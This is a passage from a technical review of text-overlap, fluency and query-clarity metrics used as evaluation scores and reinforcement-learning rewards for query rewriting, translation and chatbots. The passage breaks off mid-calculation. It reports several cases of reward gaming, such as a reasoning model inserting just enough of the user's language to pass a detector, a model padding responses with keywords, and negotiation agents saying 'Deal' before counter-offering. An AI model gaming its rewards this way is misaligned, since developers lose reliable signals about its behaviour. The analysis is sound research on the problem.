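| None (original question) | 48.95 | 38.41 | 61.06 | 30.98 | 69.71 |
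| Rules that replace pronouns | 48.99 | 38.17 | 54.95 | 30.84 | 73.40 |
| BART, supervised only | 53.60 | 41.26 | 64.20 | 39.33 | 74.00 |
| BART, then ROUGE-L reward | 53.74 | 41.33 | 64.25 | 39.52 | 74.01 |
| BART, then answer F1 reward | 54.27 | 41.91 | 62.32 | 37.79 | 72.09 |
| BART, then confidence reward | 54.61 | 41.91 | 57.47 | 34.18 | 68.21 |
| Human rewrites | 54.53 | 42.41 | – | – | – |

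Training on ROUGE-L changed almost nothing, even ROUGE-L itself. Chen and colleagues explain that the supervised stage had already pursued nearly the same goal.

The two rewards based on ALBERT's output moved the scores in opposite directions. Confidence training raised answer F1 by about one point over the supervised model and lowered BLEU-1 by almost seven. The rewriter with the best answers therefore has a lower BLEU-1 than the original questions, whose answers are the worst in the table. Its BLEU-4 is still higher than theirs, which fits the hand-scored example.

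ROUGE-L can also rise without improving the answers. The rule-based system replaces pronouns with the names it takes them to refer to, which brings ROUGE-L to within a point of the supervised model's score. But its answer F1 is no better than that of the original questions.

Confidence may have worked better than F1 because it varies more. Chen and colleagues point out that a small change to a question often leaves the answer, and therefore its F1, unchanged. The sampled rewrite and the baseline then get equal rewards, so the rewriter learns nothing from comparing them, but the model's confidence can still differ between the two. Confidence is also a proxy, though, since a model can be confident in a wrong answer.

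The confidence reward raised F1 by 1.01 points, a statistically significant but small gain. Supervised training had already closed 4.65 points of the 5.58-point gap between the original questions and the human rewrites. The final rewriter beats the human rewrites by 0.08 points on F1 but trails them by 0.50 points on exact match, so it is fairer to call it level with them than better.

Another experiment in the same paper suggests that most of the fall in BLEU was unnecessary. Chen and colleagues repeated the supervised stage with half of the data, which gave an F1 of 53.52 and a BLEU-1 of 63.83. Confidence training on the same half raised F1 to 54.76 and lowered BLEU-1 to 62.13. Using all the questions for confidence training instead raised F1 only slightly more, to 54.84, but lowered BLEU-1 to 57.86. The size of a fall in BLEU therefore does not indicate how much the answers improved.

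On CAsT-19, a smaller document-search test, Chen and colleagues continued training with a reward for word matches between the query and the documents. MRR rose from 61.49 to 63.20, while BLEU-1 fell from 75.12 to 71.92. Human rewrites scored much higher, with an MRR of 87.06.

### Which rewrites people preferred

A low BLEU score may reflect a problem with the rewrite or with the reference. Chen and colleagues checked this by showing annotators pairs of rewrites for 200 randomly chosen test questions. They hid which system had written each rewrite and randomised the order. Each pair got at least two judgements, and more if there was a tie.

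| Annotators' judgement | Against human rewrites | Against supervised BART |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence-trained rewrite is better | 105 (52.5%) | 121 (60.5%) |
| Confidence-trained rewrite is worse | 58 (29.0%) | 39 (19.5%) |
| Both are good | 33 (16.5%) | 28 (14.0%) |
| Both are bad | 4 (2.0%) | 12 (6.0%) |

The annotators therefore preferred the confidence-trained rewrite to the human rewrite, which BLEU uses as its reference, almost twice as often as the reverse. Part of the low BLEU score must come from how little the references add. Many of the human rewrites printed in the paper only replace a pronoun with a name. In one case, the human rewrite is a question about what Lindbergh did after he landed. The confidence-trained rewriter added the aerodrome, the time to the minute and the full date. By my count, only 7 of the 20 words in its version match the reference, for a BLEU-1 of 0.35,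 yet the annotators judged it the best version.

However, the instructions encouraged such choices. Annotators were told to prefer the question that was readable and gave "more accurate information", and in a worked example the preferred question was "was the song by Winans popular" rather than a version without the singer's name. Someone reading these questions on a screen might prefer the short Lindbergh question. The annotators also didn't judge the answers, so their preference is not evidence that the extra detail improved the answers.

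Some of the added detail is wrong or changes the question. In a question about the film director Paul Verhoeven, the confidence-trained rewriter replaced his name with James Cameron's and appended a film title. Another rewrite limited a general question about the topics of Rush Limbaugh's radio show to the 1970s. BLEU penalises a harmful addition and a helpful one equally if they have the same length and position, because neither matches the reference.

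### How closely overlap follows human judgement

Anantha, Vakulenko and colleagues (2020), in *Open-Domain Question Answering Goes Conversational via Question Rewriting*, tested BLEU and its alternatives against human judgments while building QReCC, the conversational benchmark on which Coelho and colleagues later tested their search rewriter. They trained a model to rewrite questions, ran it on 10,000 of them and had people mark each rewrite as correct or incorrect. A correct rewrite had to capture the context and make sense on its own, but its wording could differ from the reference. They then calculated the Pearson correlation between each automatic score and these marks, where 1 means a perfect linear relationship and 0 means none.

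| Measure | Correlation with human judgement |
|---|---|
| Overlap between the top ten Google results for the rewrite and the reference | 0.80 |
| Similarity in meaning according to the Universal Sentence Encoder | 0.67 |
| ROUGE-1 recall | 0.63 |
| BLEU | 0.58 |
| ROUGE-L (F) | 0.58 |
| Exact match with the reference, ignoring word order and common words | 0.56 |
| ROUGE-1 precision | 0.51 |

BLEU is informative but does little better than checking whether the rewrite and the reference contain the same set of words. Human judgement agreed more closely with ROUGE-1 recall than with ROUGE-1 precision. Recall falls when a rewrite leaves out a reference word, and precision falls when it adds a word that isn't in the reference, so this suggests that missing words were a better sign of a bad rewrite than extra ones. BLEU is based on precision, and its brevity penalty only partly accounts for missing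 words.

Both kinds of overlap also weight all words equally. Anantha and colleagues give two examples with the same ROUGE-1 recall of 0.75. One rewrite has "Jr" where the reference has "Jrs", which is harmless, and the other drops "Marquez" from a question about when Gabriel Garcia Marquez died. The Universal Sentence Encoder, a model that converts sentences into vectors, scores the harmless change slightly higher, at 0.96 against 0.91. The search-based measure has the best correlation overall, but it ranks this pair in the wrong order, with 0.60 for the harmless change and 0.78 for the missing surname.

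The correlations were measured only on rewrites from a model that had learned from human rewrites. Under the QReCC guidelines, the people writing these had to stay as close to the original question as possible, so a correct rewrite tends to resemble the reference. A rewriter trained on answers may add correct details that no reference contains, and the study didn't test such a rewriter. The human raters also marked the rewrites rather than the answers they led to, so even a correlation of 1 would not show that the score predicts correct answers.

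Anantha and colleagues recommend using text overlap to compare models quickly during development, and the slower search-based measure to evaluate the best few. This is reasonable as long as all the models were trained on similar data.

### BLEU as a reward in translation

Machine translation researchers began using BLEU as a reward early because it was their standard measure and reinforcement learning let them optimise it directly.

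The best-documented case is *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016). The researchers first trained their models to imitate human translations until the models stopped improving. They then used reinforcement learning with GLEU, a variant of BLEU, as the reward, because BLEU was designed for whole test sets and works poorly on single sentences. GLEU is the lower of precision and recall over all n-grams of one to four words. They also kept a small weight on the original imitation objective to stabilise training.

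For English to French, they combined eight models into one system and had people rate 500 translations from 0 to 6.

| System | BLEU | Human rating |
|---|---|---|
| Older phrase-based system | 37.0 | 3.87 |
| Neural system before reinforcement learning | 40.35 | 4.46 |
| Neural system after reinforcement learning | 41.16 | 4.44 |
| Human translation | – | 4.82 |

The move from the older system to the neural one raised BLEU by 3.35 points and the human rating by 0.59. Reinforcement learning raised BLEU by 0.81 points. At the same rate, the human rating should have risen by about 0.14, but it fell by 0.02. The researchers offer three possible explanations: 500 examples may be too few, the BLEU gain may be too small for people to notice, or BLEU may not match what people perceive as quality. The data aren't enough to tell which is correct. Even so, the result led Google to leave reinforcement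 learning out of its experiments on production data.

Later work suggests the same, though it used automatic metrics instead of human raters. *Structured Document Translation via Format Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compared several rewards for translating documents with markup. Rewarding BLEU did not produce the largest gain on COMET, a metric trained on human ratings of translations. The paper calls this reward overfitting.

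Many translation systems now use learned measures as the reward, sometimes alongside a narrower measure of overlap. *Hunyuan-MT Technical Report* (2025) combines a COMET-type score with ratings from a large language model. It also rewards matching key terms in the reference, because the general scores can miss terminology errors. *MT-R1-Zero* (2025) includes a reward that adds BLEU to a learned score.

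A system trained this way can handle idioms considerably better than an earlier one and still have a similar BLEU score. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieve What Helps, Only When It Helps*, trained a translation model to decide when to look up background information, with a reward based on COMET and a language-model evaluator. On Chinese idioms translated into English, its BLEU was 24.62, slightly below the 24.95 of an earlier method called CSC, but it scored 0.728 against CSC's 0.643 on one of the paper's measures of idiom translation.

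### BLEU as a reward for following instructions

The strongest evidence in BLEU's favour comes from training chatbots. In *BLEUBERI*, Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025) asked whether BLEU could replace a reward model, a neural network trained on human preferences to score responses. They first checked how often each measure gave the higher score to the response users preferred, using about 900 pairs of chatbot responses.

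BLEU agreed with the users 74.2% of the time when it had five references written by strong language models. Two reward models agreed 76.7% and 77.6% of the time, and always choosing the longer response gave 65.1%. BLEU's agreement depended heavily on the quality of the references, and it fell to 60.9%, below the length baseline, with a single reference from a very small model.

Chang and colleagues then used BLEU as the reward in GRPO. They collected 50,000 prompts with reference responses and trained on the 5,000 where the starting model's responses had the lowest BLEU. The table gives the average over four benchmarks where a language model judged the responses.

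| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| BLEU reward | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
| Reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |
| Supervised, one pass | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
| Supervised, same number of steps as GRPO | 45.8 | 37.7 | 32.1 |

BLEU was clearly a useful reward. A random reward raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score by only one point and made the 3-billion-parameter model worse. In a human comparison of 120 response pairs, one annotator rated the BLEU-trained 7B model at least as good as the one trained with a reward model in 67.5% of cases, and the other did so in 52.5%. Both annotators were co-authors, but they didn't know which model had written which response. The BLEU-trained model also made a smaller share of unsupported factual claims on each of three sets of questions.

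But supervised training on the same references for the same number of steps did as well or better on the two Qwen models. Chang and colleagues warn that no comparison between the two methods is entirely fair. Even so, the table is better evidence for imitating these references than for choosing reinforcement learning on BLEU over supervised training.

The BLEU-trained 3B model also opened 51.6% of its responses with "Certainly!". BLEU doesn't explain this, since fewer than 1% of the references open with the word. Chang and colleagues suspect that GRPO amplified a slight tendency already present in the Qwen models. Buck and colleagues' rewriter may have picked up the phrase "What is name" in a similar way.

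BLEU's agreement with human preferences before training was only a weak guide to how well it would work as a reward. Chang and colleagues trained the 7B model on references from five different language models. Across the five sets of references, BLEU's agreement with human preferences had a correlation of 0.34 with the trained model's score, which means little with so few cases. With references from Gemini-2.5-Pro, BLEU agreed with human preferences 69.5% of the time, but training on them produced an average score of 34.6, almost the same as the starting model. This may be because Gemini's references averaged 670 tokens while training cut responses off at 512, so the brevity penalty would have lowered the score of many responses regardless of their content.

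BLEU compared less favourably in *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which trained Qwen2.5-3B on 10,000 prompts. The BLEU reward raised the average score on five instruction-following benchmarks from 9.6 to 23.8, but supervised training reached 26.7 and training with a reward model reached 28.8. The choice of prompts may explain part of the difference from BLEUBERI, because Jiang and colleagues sampled theirs at random, whereas Chang and colleagues chose the hardest. In BLEUBERI's tests with 1,000 prompts, training on the hardest prompts gave an average score of 45.3, random prompts 40.7 and the easiest 33.4, which is below the starting model's score.

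Jiang and colleagues did better by rewarding overlap with only the key words in each reference. A language model picked these words, about 15% of the reference's length, and the reward measured how well a response reproduced them in the same order. Together with checks on style, such as length and formatting, this raised the average to 31.1. Choosing 15% of the words at random instead gave 27.0. When the reward counted only how many key words appeared, ignoring their order and any repetition, the model padded its responses to include more of them, and the average fell to 17.8. Selecting the important words fixes the weakness in the "Marquez" example, but the reward must still penalise padding.

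### When copying the reference is worth rewarding

An overlap reward seems to help most when the model's initial outputs are far from good references. The Qwen models in BLEUBERI could not yet follow instructions reliably, and BLEUBERI selected the prompts on which their outputs resembled the references least. To match the references more closely, the models had to answer the question, use the right format and get facts right. Google's translation model and Chen and colleagues' rewriter had already learned from the same kind of human text that the overlap reward used, so they had much less to gain from it.

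Text length probably matters too. A chatbot's response can be hundreds of words long, so a few different phrases barely change its score, but one additional detail in a seven-word question can halve the precision.

For a rewriter, the references also limit what imitation can achieve. In instruction following, the response is the final product, so a response that closely matches an excellent reference is itself excellent. A rewritten question is an input to another system, and the people who wrote the references weren't writing for that system. A rewriter that reproduced every human rewrite in CANARD word for word would have a perfect BLEU score and an answer F1 of 54.53, only 0.93 points above the supervised model. The confidence-trained rewriter reached that F1 with a much lower BLEU.

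## Fluency as judged by a language model

BLEU and ROUGE need a human rewrite to compare with. A fluency score needs only a language model, so a developer can compute it for any text a rewriter produces, even during training. It measures how predictable the text is, and predictable text is usually good English.

### From token probabilities to perplexity

A language model reads a text from left to right and gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it. For a text of $T$ tokens $w_1, \dots, w_T$, the average token log-probability is

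$$\ell = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})$$

and perplexity is $e^{-\ell}$. A higher $\ell$ means a lower perplexity and a more predictable text. Suppose the four tokens of a short question get probabilities of 0.1, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.01. Their product is 0.0001, so $\ell$ is about −2.3 and the perplexity is 10. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

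Perplexity is based on the average log-probability per token because longer texts would usually score worse if the log-probabilities were only summed. But averaging also lets likely tokens offset unlikely ones. Suppose a rewrite has six tokens, each with a log-probability of −9, and three common tokens, each with a log-probability of −3, are added in front of them. If the original six keep their scores, the average rises from −9 to −7 and the perplexity falls from about 8,100 to about 1,100, although the original text is no better.

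The Active Question Answering rewriter put "What is name" in front of nearly every question, which would have had this effect. *Analyzing Language Learned by an Active Question Answering Agent* (Buck, Bulian and colleagues, 2018) therefore removed the phrase from all the questions before scoring them.

A developer can catch this kind of inflation by checking which tokens account for a difference in perplexity. *Is my model perplexed for the right reason?* (2026) compares pairs of prompts, one correct and one incorrect, and calculates how much of the difference in perplexity falls on the "pivotal" tokens, which make one prompt right and the other wrong. If most of the difference comes from other tokens, a lower perplexity for the correct prompt is weak evidence that the model has recognised the error.

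### Adding fluency to the reward

Chen, Yu and Wang (2021), who worked at the investment company Vanguard, wanted fluent rewrites so that a system could show customers a reworded question and ask whether it was what they meant. In *Exploring Fluent Query Reformulations with Text-to-Text Transformers and Reinforcement Learning*, they took the published Active Question Answering rewriter as it was before reinforcement learning and retrained it in several ways, with BiDAF's answer F1 as the reward.

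In one version they added a fluency term to the reward:

$$R_f = \frac{1}{1 + H}, \qquad H = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(r_t \mid r_1, \dots, r_{t-1}, q_0)$$

Here $r_1, \dots, r_T$ are the tokens of the rewrite and $q_0$ is the original question. If the typical token has a probability of 0.5, $H$ is 0.69 and the term equals 0.59. At a typical probability of 0.9, the term equals 0.90.

Because $p$ is the rewriter's own probability, the term rewards the rewriter for assigning high probability to its own output, and any phrase it produces every time counts as perfectly fluent. The term also works against the entropy bonus used in the same training run to keep the output varied. A separate, fixed language model would avoid both problems, though common phrases would still inflate its score.

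Of the variants, the one with the fluency term came closest to the original method's F1, and none did meaningfully better than the original. That variant also changed how the baseline was calculated, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the fluency term. The printed examples are not encouraging. For a clue about a Jackie Chan film, this version produced 27 words that include "old west" three times and end with "is it made from the is it". BiDAF still found the right answer, so the rewrite received a perfect F1 score.

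Chen, Yu and Wang also tried to penalise repetition directly, using unlikelihood training. At each position, this method adds a penalty of $-\log(1 - p(c))$ for every earlier token $c$ that the rewriter might repeat, so the penalty grows as repetition becomes more probable. This was the only variant that failed to learn from the reward.

One possible reason is that Chen, Yu and Wang multiply the whole loss, including the penalty, by the advantage. When a rewrite scores below average, the advantage is negative, so the penalty changes sign and training makes repetition more likely. They don't test this explanation. Repetition may also have helped BiDAF, in which case the reward encouraged the repetition that the penalty was meant to reduce.

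### A rewriter that starts from better English

Changing the starting model did more for fluency than changing the reward. Chen, Yu and Wang replaced the translation-based rewriter with T5, a Google language model of about the same size, pretrained on a large body of general text. They trained it briefly on duplicate questions from Quora and on pairs of ill-formed and well-formed questions, such as "Spaghetti carbonara, mixing" and "How to mix a spaghetti carbonara?", then applied reinforcement learning with the same BiDAF reward.

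The T5 rewriter reached a validation F1 of about 0.37 and learned almost three times as fast as the older rewriter, which reached 0.38 after nine days on one GPU.

To measure fluency, they trained a second T5 model to predict human ratings. Five people had marked each question in its training data as well-formed or not, so the average mark has six possible values, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2. The model predicted the exact average 42.3% of the time. It predicted whether the average was at least 0.8 with 79.6% accuracy, compared with an estimated human ceiling of 88.4%. The model is therefore more useful for comparing averages over thousands of rewrites than for judging a single rewrite.

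| Text | Average well-formedness | Rated 0 | Rated 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stripped clues | 0.03 | 89.0% | 0.1% |
| Older rewriter, before reinforcement learning | 0.21 | 55.9% | 6.6% |
| Older rewriter, after | 0.04 | 88.1% | 1.1% |
| T5 rewriter, before | 0.79 | 5.7% | 60.8% |
| T5 rewriter, after | 0.11 | 70.9% | 2.3% |

The trained T5 rewriter is more fluent than the older one at nearly the same F1, but its output still isn't fluent. Training cut its fluency score by 86%, compared with 82% for the older rewriter, so it ended higher only because it started from a more fluent model.

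With longer training, the F1 score on validation questions eventually fell while the reward on training questions did not, which suggests overfitting. The rewrites became more repetitive at the same time, so in this case a loss of fluency did accompany worse answers.

The rater and the language model that Buck and colleagues used also ranked the older rewriter's output differently. The language model assigned the final rewrites a lower probability than the stripped clues, while the rater scored the rewrites slightly higher. Chen, Yu and Wang don't mention removing "What is name" before rating, so this question-like opening may have raised the rater's scores.

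Neither measure compares the rewrite with the original question. One clue describes the 1909 Nobel prize winner who failed the entrance exams of the University of Bologna. Before reinforcement learning, the T5 rewriter turned it into a grammatical question about how to prove that this had happened, and placed the university in "Bosnia and Herzegovina, Italy". Afterwards it wrote "What 1909 nobel prize winner failed entrance exams univ bologna, italy?", which is rough English but keeps the clue's meaning. BiDAF answered both rewrites correctly, so even the end-task reward didn't separate them on this clue.

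For Vanguard's purpose, a fluent rewrite that changes the meaning is worse than a clumsy one that keeps it. One customer complained that a piece of work "hasnt been touched in two weeks". The older rewriter, before reinforcement learning, turned this into a question in which the work had been touched.

### Fluent rewrites and intent classification

Chen, Yu and Wang tested the T5 rewriter on another downstream system, a classifier that sorts customer queries by intent. The reward was 1 for the right category, 0.5 for a wrong category under the same parent, and 0 otherwise.

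| Input to the classifier | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Raw queries | 0.6010 | 0.6064 |
| Fluent rewrites, before reinforcement learning | 0.5883 | 0.5941 |
| Rewrites after reinforcement learning | 0.6207 | 0.6267 |

Compared with the raw queries, the fluent rewrites lowered accuracy by 1.3 points, but after reinforcement learning the rewrites raised it by 2.0 points. Chen, Yu and Wang think the fluent rewrites had drifted from what customers meant because the rewriter had learned from public questions unlike Vanguard's.

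Another likely cause is that the classifier was trained on raw queries, so the polished questions resembled its training data less than the originals did. Similarly, BiDAF was trained on stripped clues, so fluent questions were less like its training data. A general language model measures how ordinary a text is, but the downstream system's accuracy depends partly on how closely the text resembles that system's own training data.

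### Language drift

Language drift is a gradual departure from ordinary language during reinforcement learning. In a well-known early case, *Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017) trained agents to negotiate in English. Two agents had to divide a few books, hats and balls. Each was given only its own values for the items, and its reward was the total value of its share, up to 10 points. If they failed to agree, both got nothing.

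The agents first learned to imitate 5,808 negotiations between people. Reinforcement learning then raised the probability of messages that led to good deals. The reward doesn't depend on whether those messages are in ordinary English. If "ball ball to me" gets the same deal as "I'd like both balls", it earns the same reward, so reinforcement learning doesn't move the agent back toward the normal sentence.

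When Lewis and colleagues let both agents learn at once, the agents' language moved away from English. Two agents that learn together can change what a phrase means if both adopt the new meaning. They therefore trained one agent against a fixed partner that had only learned to imitate people. They also added one update on human dialogues after every four reinforcement updates.

| | Imitation only | After reinforcement learning |
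|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on messages written by people | 5.47 | 5.86 |
| Score against the imitation model | 5.4 | 7.1 |
| Score against people | 4.7 | 4.3 |
| Negotiations with people that ended in a deal | 76.5% | 67.3% |

With these precautions, the language changed only a little. This perplexity measures how well the agent predicts human messages, not how fluent its own messages are. Lewis and colleagues point out that it could rise simply because the agent had adopted a different negotiating strategy. They also read the new sentences their models produced and found that nearly all were fluent English.

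Yet the trained agent scored lower against people than the version that only imitated them. It had learned to bargain hard, and agents trained this way often repeated the same demand in new words. This worked on the fixed partner, but people walked away from the negotiation.

Meanings can drift even when the sentences stay fluent. The strongest version of the system, which also simulated how a conversation might continue before choosing a message, sometimes opened with "Deal" or "I agree" and then made a counter-offer. This frustrated the people negotiating with it, but no fluency score would have detected the problem. Lewis and colleagues suggest that the simulations predicted these offers would be accepted because messages that begin this way usually come last in the human dialogues.

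Buck and colleagues compare their rewriter's broken questions to this result. A fixed downstream system limits drift because the rewriter cannot change how that system responds to words. But a rewriter trained against BiDAF only had to keep the words that BiDAF could match, in any order and any number.

### Ungrammatical prompts

Prompts can drift much further from fluent English. RLPrompt (2022) uses reinforcement learning to find a short prompt that makes a fixed language model do a task. It produces one prompt for the whole task, whereas a query rewriter produces a new text for each input. One test task was to reverse the sentiment of a review while keeping the rest of its content, so that "The food is disgusting" becomes "The food is delicious". One of the learned prompts was "Parameters Comparison )=( Compare either".

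RLPrompt also tested a version that could only choose tokens that kept the prompt fluent. It produced prompts such as "I love my life (". The table shows the results with GPT-2-xl as the fixed model. The joint score multiplies the three preceding measures for each sentence and averages the products.

| Prompt | Perplexity of the prompt | Content kept | Right sentiment | Fluency of the output | Joint score |
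|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 37.4 | 94.8 | 97.6 | 33.6 |
| Five random tokens | – | 39.6 | 93.8 | 97.8 | 34.7 |
| Written by people | – | 64.2 | 91.5 | 93.2 | 53.4 |
| Learned, fluent tokens only | 82 | 52.4 | 96.2 | 94.6 | 46.7 |
| Learned, any tokens | 254,000 | 72.1 | 94.2 | 89.5 | 61.4 |

The unrestricted prompts did better overall because they kept much more of the content, although the fluent prompts did better on sentiment and output fluency. Prompts written by people also beat the learned fluent prompts, so the restricted search did not find the best readable prompts. The five-token limit may have contributed, since it leaves little room for an instruction.

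Many of the odd prompts that RLPrompt found using a small model worked as well or better on a larger one, though prompts found using large models often did much worse on small ones.

*Toward Human Readable Prompt Tuning* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2022) reports a different result from rewarding fluency lightly instead of requiring it. The method adjusts a prompt using the language model's gradients, with a weight of 0.003 on fluency and 0.997 on the task.

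| Task | Accuracy without the fluency term | Accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 87.6 | 88.9 |
| Amazon reviews | 75.3 | 86.4 |
| News topics (AG News) | 74.6 | 76.4 |

Accuracy rose on all three tasks, but the prompts were still far from normal English. On film reviews, the typical perplexity fell from about 940,000 but was still about 19,000. Shi and colleagues tried five weights and report the lowest, 0.003, because it worked best.

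Some of the shorter prompts were readable but didn't describe the task at all. Putting `Kubrick, "The Shining`, which has a perplexity of 13, in front of film reviews gave an accuracy of 87.5%. A string of fragments with a perplexity above a million gave 87.6%. Without a prompt, accuracy was 66.5%.

Shi and colleagues found that effective prompts were related to the subject of the task and corrected the model's bias towards certain answers. A prompt can do both without being a sentence. For example, a model that predicts "positive" too often can become more accurate when prompted with a word like "disappointing".

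### Why lower-perplexity prompts can still be better

Gonen, Iyer and colleagues (2022) reached a seemingly opposite conclusion in *Demystifying Prompts in Language Models via Perplexity Estimation*. They proposed that a prompt works better when its language is familiar to the model, and measured familiarity by perplexity. They wrote a few prompts for each task, made about 100 paraphrases with another language model and machine translation, and tested them all on the large models OPT-175B and Bloom.

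The wording of a prompt made a large difference to accuracy. On AG News, OPT scored 40.9% with "What is this piece of news regarding?" and 71.2% with "What is the most accurate label for this news article?" Most correlations between perplexity and performance were negative, as expected, but they varied by task. The table gives the correlation between perplexity and accuracy for four of the tasks. It also gives the average gain in accuracy points from using the three prompts with the lowest perplexity instead of the hand-written ones.

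| Task | OPT correlation | OPT gain | Bloom correlation | Bloom gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News (topics) | −0.77 | +6.5 | −0.44 | −12.5 |
| Newspop (topics) | −0.20 | +10.2 | −0.59 | +10.0 |
| DBpedia (topics) | −0.51 | −5.7 | −0.35 | +1.0 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | +0.14 | +1.4 | −0.08 | +2.5 |

Across all seven classification tasks, choosing prompts by perplexity gained 1.8 points with OPT and 2.3 with Bloom, without labelled examples. But on AG News with Bloom, the three prompts with the lowest perplexity scored 12.5 points below the hand-written ones, even though lower-perplexity prompts were generally better.

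Familiarity may not be the whole cause either. In a word-translation task, prompts with quotation marks around the words had both lower perplexity and better results. Among those prompts alone, OPT's correlation between perplexity and performance was −0.28 to −0.38, weaker than the −0.44 to −0.48 across all prompts. On average, the two models shared seven of their ten lowest-perplexity prompts but only three of their ten most accurate ones.

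These results are compatible with RLPrompt's because the two studies used different sets of prompts. Gonen and colleagues tested only readable descriptions of the task, and they warn that their findings may not hold for arbitrary strings of tokens. Their prompts hardly differ in meaning, so perplexity mostly reflects how natural the wording is.

RLPrompt searched a far larger set. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $3 \times 10^{23}$ possible five-token prompts, nearly all of them gibberish. A typical one is useless, as the row for random tokens shows, but RLPrompt has to find only one exception. Fluent prompts can therefore work better on average even if the best prompt is not fluent.

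The same reasoning explains why a fluency rule hurt RLPrompt and a small fluency bonus helped Shi and colleagues. Write $V$ for the set of all prompts, $F$ for the fluent ones and $J(z)$ for how well prompt $z$ does the task. Since $F$ is part of $V$,

$$\max_{z \in F} J(z) \le \max_{z \in V} J(z)$$

A strict fluency rule only excludes prompts, so it can never raise the best available score. But real searches rarely find the best prompt, and a mild preference for fluency can steer them towards regions where good prompts are more common. It may also keep them away from strings that work only on the training examples.

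A query rewriter's fluency can also be measured against the kind of text that is normal for the downstream system. Gonen and colleagues measured perplexity with the same model that did the task. The closest equivalent for BiDAF would be a language model trained on stripped clues, which would probably assign lower perplexity to a string of keywords than to a grammatical question. A difference in what text is normal can't explain RLPrompt's results, because a GPT-2 model also assigned extremely low probability to its best prompts.

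### When people have to read the text

Most users never see the search queries that one program sends to another. When people do read the text, fluency is part of the end task, and a developer may accept a lower score on the rest of the task to keep it. The best-known recent example comes from reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. As with a rewrite, a reward for correct answers affects this working only through the answer it leads to.

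*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a model, R1-Zero, that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained only on rewards for correct answers and the right format. It became much better at maths, but its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For the next model, R1, DeepSeek added a language-consistency reward:

$$R_{\text{language}} = \frac{\text{words in the target language}}{\text{all words in the reasoning}}$$

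A thousand words of English reasoning with 50 Chinese words gets a language reward of 0.95. The penalty is small next to the reward for a correct answer, but it can matter a great deal under GRPO. Suppose a group consists of four correct answers, three with entirely English reasoning and one that scores 0.95. Only the language reward differs, and GRPO magnifies the difference by dividing by the standard deviation. The mixed output gets an advantage of −1.73, the same as a single wrong answer among three right ones would get if accuracy were the only reward.

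DeepSeek tested the reward on a smaller, 7-billion-parameter model. Without it, the model increasingly mixed languages in its reasoning as training went on. Adding the reward kept the language consistent, with about the same maths results and slightly worse coding results. DeepSeek kept the reward because people preferred the more readable output. But the formula counts words, so nonsense in a single language would get the maximum score.

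The loss in performance can be larger in other languages. *Beyond English-Centric Training* (2025) reports on models trained by reinforcement learning on Chinese or German problems. Without a consistency reward, they stopped reasoning in the language of their training, with a measured consistency of 0.0%. Adding the reward raised the German model's consistency to 99.9% but lowered its performance. The paper's explanation is that switching languages lets a model use the one in which it reasons best. If so, the performance lost by making reasoning readable depends on how good the model already is in the reader's language, which would explain why DeepSeek's loss was so small for English and Chinese.

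Stricter rewards can also fail. *Think Natively* (2025) introduced M-Thinker, a model that receives a penalty of −1 unless a language detector finds only the user's language in both its reasoning and its answer. Its reward also depends on how the reasoning compares with a good English version. *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* (2026) found that when a stronger model judged this comparison, M-Thinker often wrote poor, hard-to-read text full of Chinese and English words, with just enough of the user's language to pass the detector and avoid the penalty.

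Consistency also varies with the language and the difficulty of the task. *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) tested a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on maths problems at four levels of difficulty in eight languages. The model kept to the language of the question in English and Chinese, but not in Arabic, Bengali, French, Swahili or Telugu. The failures affected the final answers as well as the reasoning. A developer who checked only English, or only easy problems, could miss them.

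## Query clarity and other predictions of how well a query will work

A fluent question can still be a poor search query. Query performance prediction means estimating how well a query will work without knowing which documents are relevant. Search engineers wanted it so that a system could detect a query likely to fail and ask the user for more words. It also appeals to developers of rewriters because most predictors don't need human rewrites, labelled documents or reference answers.

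Some predictors use only the query and statistics of the collection, such as how rare the query's words are. Others run the search first and examine the results. Query clarity, one of the best known, compares the vocabulary of the documents that match the query with that of the whole collection.

### The clarity score

In *Predicting Query Performance*, Cronen-Townsend, Zhou and Croft (2002) give the example of a football fan who types "World Cup" into a collection of news articles from 1988. Most of the articles that repeatedly use those words are about chess tournaments, so the results mix two subjects. Clarity is meant to detect this kind of ambiguity.

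The calculation starts with every document $D$ that contains at least one query word. Each document gets a weight $P(D \mid Q)$, which is proportional to the probability of drawing the query's words from that document's word distribution. The weighted average of these distributions gives the vocabulary associated with the query:

$$P(w \mid Q) = \sum_D P(w \mid D)\,P(D \mid Q)$$

Clarity is the relative entropy between this distribution and that of the whole collection $C$:

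$$\text{clarity}(Q) = \sum_w P(w \mid Q)\,\log_2 \frac{P(w \mid Q)}{P(w \mid C)}$$

This is the same divergence as in the KL penalty, measured in bits. It is zero if words have the same relative frequencies in the documents that match the query as in the whole collection.

Suppose a collection has only three words, and two queries have these distributions:

| Word | Whole collection | Query about lending rates | Vague query |
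|---|---|---|---|
| year | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| bank | 0.25 | 0.625 | 0.30 |
| dog | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.20 |

For the query about lending rates, clarity is

$$0.25\log_2\tfrac{0.25}{0.50} + 0.625\log_2\tfrac{0.625}{0.25} + 0.125\log_2\tfrac{0.125}{0.25} \approx -0.25 + 0.826 - 0.125 \approx 0.45 \text{ bits}$$

For the vague query it is

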